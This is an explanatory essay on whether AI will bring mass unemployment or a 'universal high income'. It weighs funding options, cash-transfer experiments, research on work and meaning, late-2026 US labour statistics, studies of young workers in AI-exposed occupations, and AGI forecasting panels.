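The most direct route is to tax those who gain the most and pay everyone else. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Amodei of Anthropic has suggested funding long-term income support through taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Governments already know how to collect taxes and send payments, but much of their revenue now comes from taxes on wages. They would have to replace it with taxes on profits and property, which owners can move abroad more easily. A new Congress could also cut the payments.

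Musk's own version may not involve higher taxes. In his April post, he argued that AI and robots would make output grow far faster than the money supply, so the cheques would not cause inflation. That reasoning is sound if output grows that fast. Dollars in cash and bank accounts total about $23 trillion by a common broad measure. If the government created $6.75 trillion for the first year's payments, that total would rise by 29%, and output would have to rise by 29% in a year to keep prices steady, assuming people spent their money at the usual speed.

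Sanjeev Sanyal, a former economic adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that the plan would "bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. Karl Widerquist, a scholar who supports basic income, was milder in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, calling Musk's prediction about inflation possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".

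Public ownership, as in Sanders's proposed fund, would give people a share of profits instead of taxes. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used to advocate a basic income but told The Atlantic in 2026 that he now prefers "collective ownership", Rogelberg reported. A fund that paid people enough to live on would have to be about 19 times the size of Sanders's and hold well over half of everything American households own. If AI made the country's assets eight times as valuable, about a tenth of them would be enough. A government that wants such a fund should therefore acquire shares before their value rises.

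The last possibility is that everything gets so cheap that people hardly need an income. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"* describes this as part of Musk's idea. Suppose a person needs $25,000 a year to live acceptably, including $5,000 for the land under her home. If robots make everything except land 90% cheaper, the other $20,000 falls to $2,000. She then needs only $7,000 a year, but she still can't pay that without an income.

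Falling prices would help mainly by making the other routes cheaper. Paying every adult $7,000 would cost $1.9 trillion, or 6% of current output. Musk may well be right that poverty would be easy to abolish in such an economy, but somebody would still have to pay for it.

### What cash experiments have found

While employers still need people, a payment that led many of them to quit would shrink the output that funds it. Several large experiments have tested how much people cut back when they receive money with no conditions or few:

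- **United States, 1968 to 1982.** Four experiments guaranteed a minimum income to low-income families and reduced the payment as they earned more. Nearly 9,000 families took part, including those in the control groups. Philip Robins (1985), in *A Comparison of the Labor Supply Findings from the Four Negative Income Tax Experiments*, found that husbands worked about two full-time weeks a year less, and wives and single mothers about three.
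- **Finland, 2017 to 2018.** The government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month and let them keep it if they found work. Over a year that covered most of 2018, they worked six days more on average than the control group.
- **Kenya, from 2018.** The charity GiveDirectly gave money to about 23,000 people in 195 villages and none to 100 comparison villages. Some villages receive about 75 cents per adult a day for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, found that after about two years people worked no less overall, though many had moved from wage labour to their own businesses.
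- **Texas and Illinois, 2020 to 2023.** A study that Altman backed gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years and a control group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower than the control group's.

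These effects are small. In the Texas and Illinois study, people's other income fell by about 12 cents for each dollar they received. A payment of that kind would not lead most Americans to stop working.

But the experiments are weak evidence about the future Musk predicts. Most of the payments lasted only a few years, and three years of support doesn't justify abandoning a career. They were also too small to live on, since $12,000 a year is below the American poverty line. Lottery winners provide better evidence of how people respond to lasting wealth. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* (Golosov et al., 2024) estimated that winners cut their earnings by about 50 cents for each extra dollar of unearned income, four times the response in Texas and Illinois.

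The experiments also didn't change the rest of the economy. Most recipients had friends and neighbours who still went to work, no local taxpayer had to fund the payments, and employers still wanted workers. If AI could do nearly everything, people could stop working without making the country poorer. The questions would then be who pays and what people do all day, which none of these studies tested on a whole country.

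### Work and purpose

Sanders's objection would still apply even if everyone received a generous income. "It's not just economics," he wrote in the Fox News article that Fore quotes. He called work "an integral part of being human", whether the worker is a janitor or a brain surgeon, and argued that most people want to contribute to their communities.

There is good evidence that losing a job hurts people in ways that money doesn't fix. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, a similar amount of cash for almost no work, or only a small fee. Work improved mental well-being far more than cash did, and 66% of the workers were willing to continue for a week without pay. But refugees in the camps have very little else to do, so the study may overstate how much a job would help people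 who live comfortably and have many other ways to spend their time.

The most direct reply to Sanders is that people can contribute without being paid. Parents, volunteers and amateur musicians already do, and many of them would do more if they didn't need a job. Musk has worked seven days a week long after he stopped needing the money, but running Tesla and SpaceX also brings him power and fame. A janitor may have less reason to keep working if he didn't need the money.

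Part of the misery of unemployment also seems to come from being expected to work. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. Their satisfaction with life rose markedly, even though their daily lives changed little, since they had no job before or after. Retired people aren't expected to work, so they no longer had to feel they were failing. If nobody were expected to have a job, people without one might feel much better than the unemployed do today.

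Retirees have usually had a career, but a 20-year-old in 2045 might never have one. The economist Anton Korinek told Rogelberg in 2025 that people get much of their satisfaction from relationships, and that most of those now come from work. Without jobs, young people would have to meet in other ways, perhaps through sport, religion, study or local politics. Some of these take money and organisation, so a government that only sent people cheques could leave many of them financially comfortable but lonely.

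Musk takes the problem seriously. At a conference in Paris in 2024, he asked whether life has meaning if computers and robots can do everything better than people, and suggested that humans might "give AI meaning". That suggestion is too vague to help someone decide how to spend their time. His comparison of work to growing vegetables is a better answer, because gardeners enjoy growing their own tomatoes even though they know a shop sells better ones. The comparison works less well for a nurse or a builder, whose satisfaction comes largely from doing work that somebody needs.

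## Jobs data and forecasts in late 2026

Musk's prediction has until about 2045 to come true, but part of the period Hinton thought he could see clearly has already passed. He told Sanders in November 2025 that people could see ahead for "a year or two". Over the following year, the US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% to 4.0% and the number of unemployed people from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

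Each of the predictions has at least one official figure that bears on it:

| Measure | Latest US figure | For comparison | Prediction it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.0%, November 2026 | 4.5% a year earlier | Hinton's mass unemployment |
| Labour-force participation | 61.8%, November 2026 | 62.5% a year earlier | Hinton's, if people give up looking; Musk's, if they no longer need to |
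| Layoffs and discharges | 1% of employees, October 2026 | Near historic lows | The Sanders staff's 97 million lost jobs |
| Average private-sector workweek | 34.4 hours, November 2026 | The same in October | Huang's four-day week |
| Output per hour | Up 2.1% over the year to the third quarter | Low end of the past two years' range | Gates's claim that people will not be needed; Musk's abundance |
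| Labour share | 49.6%, third quarter of 2026 | At least half in every full year since 1929 | Musk's income without work; Sanders on who benefits |
| Unemployment of recent graduates | 5.6%, early 2026 | 4.0% three years earlier | Senator Warner's 25% |

### Unemployment and participation

A reasonable threshold for Hinton's "massive unemployment" is an unemployment rate of at least 10% for two years. The rate reached 10% for only one month after the 2008 financial crisis, so two years at that level would be clearly worse than that recession. Reaching 10% would take about 10 million more unemployed people than there were in November 2026.

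Low unemployment could hide job losses if people had stopped looking for work, and labour force participation did fall by 0.7 percentage points over the year. If it had stayed at 62.5%, the labour force would have had about 1.9 million more people. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to only 5.1%.

Even that is probably too pessimistic, because some of the fall is a statistical artefact. Berger (2026) explains in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* that the Bureau adopts new population estimates each January but doesn't revise the earlier months. The published figures show the labour force shrinking by a million over the year. An experimental series that applies the new estimates to earlier months shows it growing by 337,000, still a sharp slowdown from more than a million the year before.

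The Bureau also counts people who want a job but aren't looking for one or couldn't start one. They numbered 5.5 million in November, and adding them to the unemployed gives a rate of 7%. Only 328,000 had given up looking because they believed no jobs were available for them, 120,000 fewer than in October.

Job growth looks worse. *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000. The average monthly gain over the previous 12 months was only 67,000. Bill Adams, an economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Carbonaro that the country needs fewer new jobs than it used to because the workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed. Berger thinks a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month are now enough to hold unemployment steady.

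Slow job growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is destroying jobs, but the same facts make low unemployment less reassuring. If half a million fewer people join the labour force and AI eliminates half a million jobs, the number of unemployed doesn't change.

The share of the unemployed who have been out of work for 27 weeks or more is another misleadingly gloomy statistic. It reached 28% in November, the highest since 2021, but Berger points out that the number of these people, 1.9 million, has barely changed. That number would have been 24% of the larger unemployed total a year earlier. The share rose because others found work faster.

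Hiring is the weak spot. Irwin reports that employers hired at a monthly rate of 3.4% in October, and that only 2.1% of workers quit, a sign that they doubted they could find a better job. People who have jobs are keeping them, which makes it harder for others to find a first job.

### Hours, productivity and the labour share

If every private-sector employee moved from five days to four, the average workweek would fall from 34.4 hours to about 27.5. No such decline has begun. Huang gave no date for his prediction, so it can't yet be judged wrong.

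Output per hour puts a rough limit on how much labour AI can have saved so far. If employers had produced the same output with 10% fewer hours, output per hour would have risen by 11%. It rose by 2.1%, compared with an average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. If AI caused the whole difference, it would have saved 0.6% of the country's labour in a year, or about a million jobs' worth, and firms would have used at least some of that labour to produce more.

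The labour share has fallen, as Sanders feared. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Small changes in the share matter because one percentage point of US income is about $320 billion, or $2,000 for each employee.

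AI can't be responsible for most of the long decline in the labour share, which fell from about 58% in 1970 to about 53% in 2016, well before ChatGPT. The measure of income also includes the money firms need to replace worn-out equipment. AI chips go out of date quickly, so building data centres can lower the labour share without making owners much richer.

Average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% over the year to November, the slowest pace since May 2021, while inflation was near 4%, Glassdoor's chief economist Daniel Zhao told Carbonaro. Workers could therefore buy slightly less with an hour's pay, even though they produced more per hour. This is a move away from the universal high income that Musk predicts, and it can happen even when unemployment is low.

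### Young workers in exposed occupations

National figures can't show how much of a change in employment is due to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tried to isolate AI's effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of US workers. Within each age group, they compared occupations highly exposed to AI with less exposed ones, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2026.

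Researchers found no economy-wide displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The 19% is the gap in employment growth between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that between 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by 11% in the most exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the least exposed. For every 100 young workers each group had in 2022, the most exposed occupations had 89 by June 2026 and the least exposed had 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. About half of the gap comes from growth in the least exposed occupations.

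Such a large gap can coexist with low unemployment because it involves a small share of the labour force. About 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs. If two-fifths of them would normally be in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall is roughly 900,000 jobs, or about half a percent of the labour force. Many of the people who would have held those jobs presumably work elsewhere.

The gap has kept growing. One version of the 2025 paper put it at 13%, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026), and another put it at 16%, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that the gap was widening by roughly half a percentage point a month. That is about right, since an increase from zero to 19% over 43 months averages 0.44 points a month.

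*Artificial Intelligence in Finance* suggests that AI could hurt beginners more than senior staff because firms can get the same work from smaller junior teams once drafting, searching, basic analysis and coding go faster. It also cites a study of customer support in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices far more than that of experienced staff. That could make novices more attractive to hire, since they become useful sooner, or it could mean that a firm needs fewer of them. The paper leaves the net effect open.

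AI's effect on employment seems to depend on how people use it. According to *The Capability Transfer*, young workers lost ground only in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, and experienced workers gained most. Those results fit Huang's distinction between tasks and jobs better than a prediction that every office job will disappear, but they contradict his claim that AI reducing jobs is "complete nonsense".

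### Why other studies find little effect

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had minimal economic effects in Denmark, even though most employers were encouraging staff to use them and many had built their own. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay.

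Humlum and Vestergaard updated their work in March 2026 as *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, using difference-in-differences. With this method, if the monthly pay of chatbot users rises by 1,500 kroner over two years and that of similar non-users rises by 1,450, the chatbot's estimated effect is 50 kroner. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out any effect larger than 2% two years after adoption. The same was true of heavy users, early adopters and people in early-career jobs. Adopters did change occupations and reorganise their tasks.

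This is the strongest evidence that using a chatbot did not quickly change what Danes earned, but it is weaker evidence about people whom employers never hired. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer has no workplace earnings to compare from before and after adoption. Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect that reaches both, such as falling fees across a whole profession. Two years after adoption was roughly the end of 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now. Humlum himself warned in a summary of the research that "headline employment and wage numbers" will not show a change that has already begun in how people do their jobs.

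The Yale Budget Lab concluded in October 2025 that generative AI had not disrupted the US labour market. It compared how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole market had changed since November 2022 with how quickly it changed when computers and the internet arrived, according to CFO Brew's *AI’s changes to the labor market may be slow in coming* (2025).

The occupational mix is the share of workers in each occupation. If a town has 50 clerks and 50 nurses, and later has 40 clerks and 60 nurses, the mix has changed. But if it loses five of each, the mix stays the same, although a tenth of the jobs have gone. The mix also stays the same if a firm replaces its 23-year-old clerks with 45-year-old ones. The lab's method is good at detecting shifts between occupations, which automation usually causes, but it would not detect the pattern in the Stanford data.

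Age explains much of the apparent conflict. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of the workers in an exposed occupation, and their employment is 19% below normal while everyone else's is normal, the occupation's total employment is only 1.5% below normal. Researchers who look at all ages together would struggle to tell that from chance. Bharat Chandar, one of the three Stanford authors, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations when he used the government's household survey in 2025, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*.

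Other research also finds harm in particular parts of the job market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT appeared, the number of writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers, however, rose by 24%. In Britain, firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. That result is useful because it concerns firms rather than occupations, and it matches the American finding on who is affected.

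### Interest rates and timing

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues describe their findings as "early, descriptive indicators" and say they are not causal estimates. The main rival explanation is higher interest rates. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* reports that Iscenko and Millet (2026) found highly exposed occupations concentrated in information, finance and professional services, which suffer when borrowing gets expensive. Job advertisements for those occupations began falling around the time the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, started raising rates sharply in the spring of 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released.

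*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same point about timing in its title. The objection is serious because a product can't cause a decline that began before anyone could use it. Employment also lags behind job advertising. A company that stopped recruiting in mid-2022 would have had fewer young staff in 2023, and anyone comparing employment from November 2022 onward could wrongly blame AI for the drop.

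Brynjolfsson replied, according to Fortune, that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, are among the least exposed to AI. If high rates were the cause, young builders should have done worse than young programmers. This is only a partial answer. High rates hurt builders by making mortgages more expensive, but they also hurt software companies, because investors who can earn a good return elsewhere stop funding startups. However, he also found the same pattern after excluding the technology industry from the data, and after allowing for remote work.

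The later data are harder to explain with interest rates. The Federal Reserve's target rate reached 5.25 to 5.5% in 2023 and is now 3.75 to 4%, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). If high rates had opened the gap, lower rates should have started to close it, perhaps after a delay. Instead, the gap grew from 15% in data through July 2025 to 19% in data through June 2026, according to figures in *The Capability Transfer*.

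The European Central Bank and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, mainly blame young people's difficulties on a cooling economy and a mismatch between their skills and employers' needs. They could be right about young people in general while Brynjolfsson and his colleagues are right about occupations exposed to AI. A cooling economy explains why new graduates have trouble finding jobs, but it doesn't easily explain why young people's employment grew by 10% in some occupations while it fell in others.

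Most plausibly, interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom started the decline and AI has since added to it, but nobody has a good estimate of how much AI has added. Most of these studies infer AI's effect from how exposed an occupation is to it. According to a review by Brookings, a Washington think tank, researchers combine exposure or usage measures with employment data and look for a correlation. They would learn more by following firms that adopted AI at different times and recording whom each one hired.

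### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that US employers announce and records the reasons they give. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. These made up 21% of all announced cuts.

Even if all those attributions were correct, the job cuts would come to about 13,000 a month, less than 1% of October's layoffs and discharges.

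The monthly figures vary too much to track what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. A few large announcements largely determine the count, and May and November together accounted for more than 40% of the year's total. Some plans also take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30% by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*.

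Companies have a motive to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts, because a chief executive who says that AI has made 500 people unnecessary sounds more impressive to investors than one who says that sales are poor. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a sensible test from Challenger and the labour-market data firm Lightcast: a company's plan for job cuts should name the work that AI changes. A call centre that dismisses staff after software takes over half its calls would pass, but a company that removes a layer of managers would fail if it mentioned AI in the press release without naming the work that changed.

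But the count also misses job losses. A firm that used to hire 50 graduates a year and now hires 30 announces no job cuts, and the Stanford evidence suggests that AI affects employment most through reduced hiring of this kind. The attributions can therefore overstate or understate AI's effect, and they are a poor guide to the total.

They are more useful as a sign of where companies plan to use AI. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers, "not just technology companies", are now citing AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record, and employment in the industry had fallen for 13 straight months.

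Total announced job cuts fell by 41% from 2025, to 692,510. More than half of the fall came from government, which had made exceptionally deep cuts the year before, so the drop is weaker evidence against an AI jobs crisis than it seems.

### Warner's 25%

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, made the only near-term numerical prediction in the Fortune story. He warned in late 2025 that unemployment among recent graduates could reach 25% in two to three years, or between late 2027 and late 2028.

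The rate was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR). Warner was right to notice that graduates are having their hardest time in years. But to reach 25% by late 2028, the rate would have to rise by about seven points a year, 13 times its recent pace. To reach 25% by late 2027, it would have to rise at 21 times that pace. At the recent pace, it would reach 25% around 2062.

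A straight-line projection is perhaps unfair to Warner, who expects AI to speed up the rise. The rate would reach 25% on time if it doubled every 10 to 15 months. At that pace, graduate unemployment should be approaching 10% by the end of 2026. Over the year to November, unemployment among all graduates aged 25 and over fell from 2.9% to 2.4%. Most of them are well into their careers, so their rate could fall even while the youngest struggle to find work. But it does show that AI hasn't yet made a degree a disadvantage in general.

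Even after the 2007 to 2009 recession, unemployment among recent graduates peaked at roughly 7%. For Warner to be right, AI would have to push the rate to more than three times that peak within two years. On present evidence this is very unlikely, though it could happen if a recession struck while companies were learning to manage without juniors.

If Warner were right, the result would be a disaster for one generation of graduates, but hardly the mass unemployment Hinton warned of. If 10 million recent graduates are in the labour force, raising their unemployment rate from 5.6% to 25% would put another 1.9 million people out of work. The national rate would rise by about 1.1 points, to just over 5%.

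The unemployment rate can also understate the harm to graduates. Those who can't find professional work often take jobs in shops or bars, and then count as employed. If AI closes off the usual first jobs, graduate unemployment could stay in single figures while graduates' prospects get much worse.

### What forecasting panels expect

Current data can't settle predictions for 2035 or 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers to a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) asked between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

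Under the panel's definition, the AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks.

The institute asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and if so, in which year. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this. The widely quoted date of 2050 is the median expert's forecast of the year if it does happen. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

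Leaving out the condition makes the experts' forecast look earlier than it is. Multiplying the two medians isn't strictly correct, since different people gave them, but it gives a fair idea of the overall probabilities:

| By the end of | Chance if it happens this century | Approximate overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

Musk's 20-year deadline falls in November 2045. Interpolating between the experts' forecasts implies a chance of about 30% that this kind of AI will exist by then. Musk's prediction requires more than the panel's definition, which excludes all the physical work he expects robots to do and doesn't cover whether people without wages would have an income. His timetable is therefore well ahead of the panel's, though a 30% chance of such an important part of it is substantial.

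The definition doesn't fit Hinton's warning neatly either. An AI accountant that cost five times as much as a person would threaten few accountants' jobs. The delay might be short, though, because if the AI's cost then halved every year, it would match a person's in a little over two years. AI could also eliminate a great many jobs without meeting the definition, for example by replacing most call-centre workers and paralegals while being unable to match a top lawyer.

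These questions concerned what AI will be able to do and how it will affect society. The published results contain no forecast of unemployment or labour force participation, so the panel did not give 2050 as a date for mass unemployment.

Their shorter-term forecasts already look slow. The institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, succeeding 80% of the time. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the public 2037. When the survey opened, the best result was an hour and a half. Before it closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes, already within the range the experts and superforecasters expected for the end of the year. If task length doubles every seven months, the trend Hinton cited on CNN, AI should reach eight hours in early 2027.

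Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that nearly everybody had underestimated its progress. Superforecasters and the public missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still guessed too low, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd also guessed too low, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September.

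Todd's scores are a good reason to make the panel's dates earlier. It is hard to say how much earlier, because forecasters who predict too little progress on next year's mathematics test don't necessarily predict too little change by 2050. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts and especially its superforecasters raised their estimates of how much AI will have changed society by 2040.

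### Faster AI and slower job losses

In the year to November 2026, AI improved faster than most forecasters expected, but US unemployment fell. Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress therefore did not necessarily underestimate job losses.

While firms use AI for only a small share of the work it could do, job losses depend more on how fast firms reorganise than on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI could do 60% of the work in an economy, firms use it for a tenth of that, and they cut staff to match half of the time it saves. The result is a 3% loss of jobs, before counting any new ones. If AI improves until it could do 90% of the work and nothing else changes, the loss rises only to 4.5%. If AI doesn't improve but firms use it for half of what it can do, the loss is 15%.

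Those decisions take time because a bank has to connect the software to its records, satisfy its regulator and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Improving the software's score on a mathematics test doesn't help with any of that.

But adoption has also been faster than forecasters expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. That is still only 0.6% of what US employers spend on pay and benefits. If all of it came from replacing American workers at half their cost, it would account for 2 million lost jobs. Much of it comes from other sources, so the true number must be much lower.

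If that revenue doubled every year for three years, the same calculation would give 16 million displaced jobs, enough to push unemployment above 10% if few of those workers found other work. Such growth would be a better early sign that Hinton's prediction was coming true than any benchmark, especially if firms were also hiring fewer people over 25.
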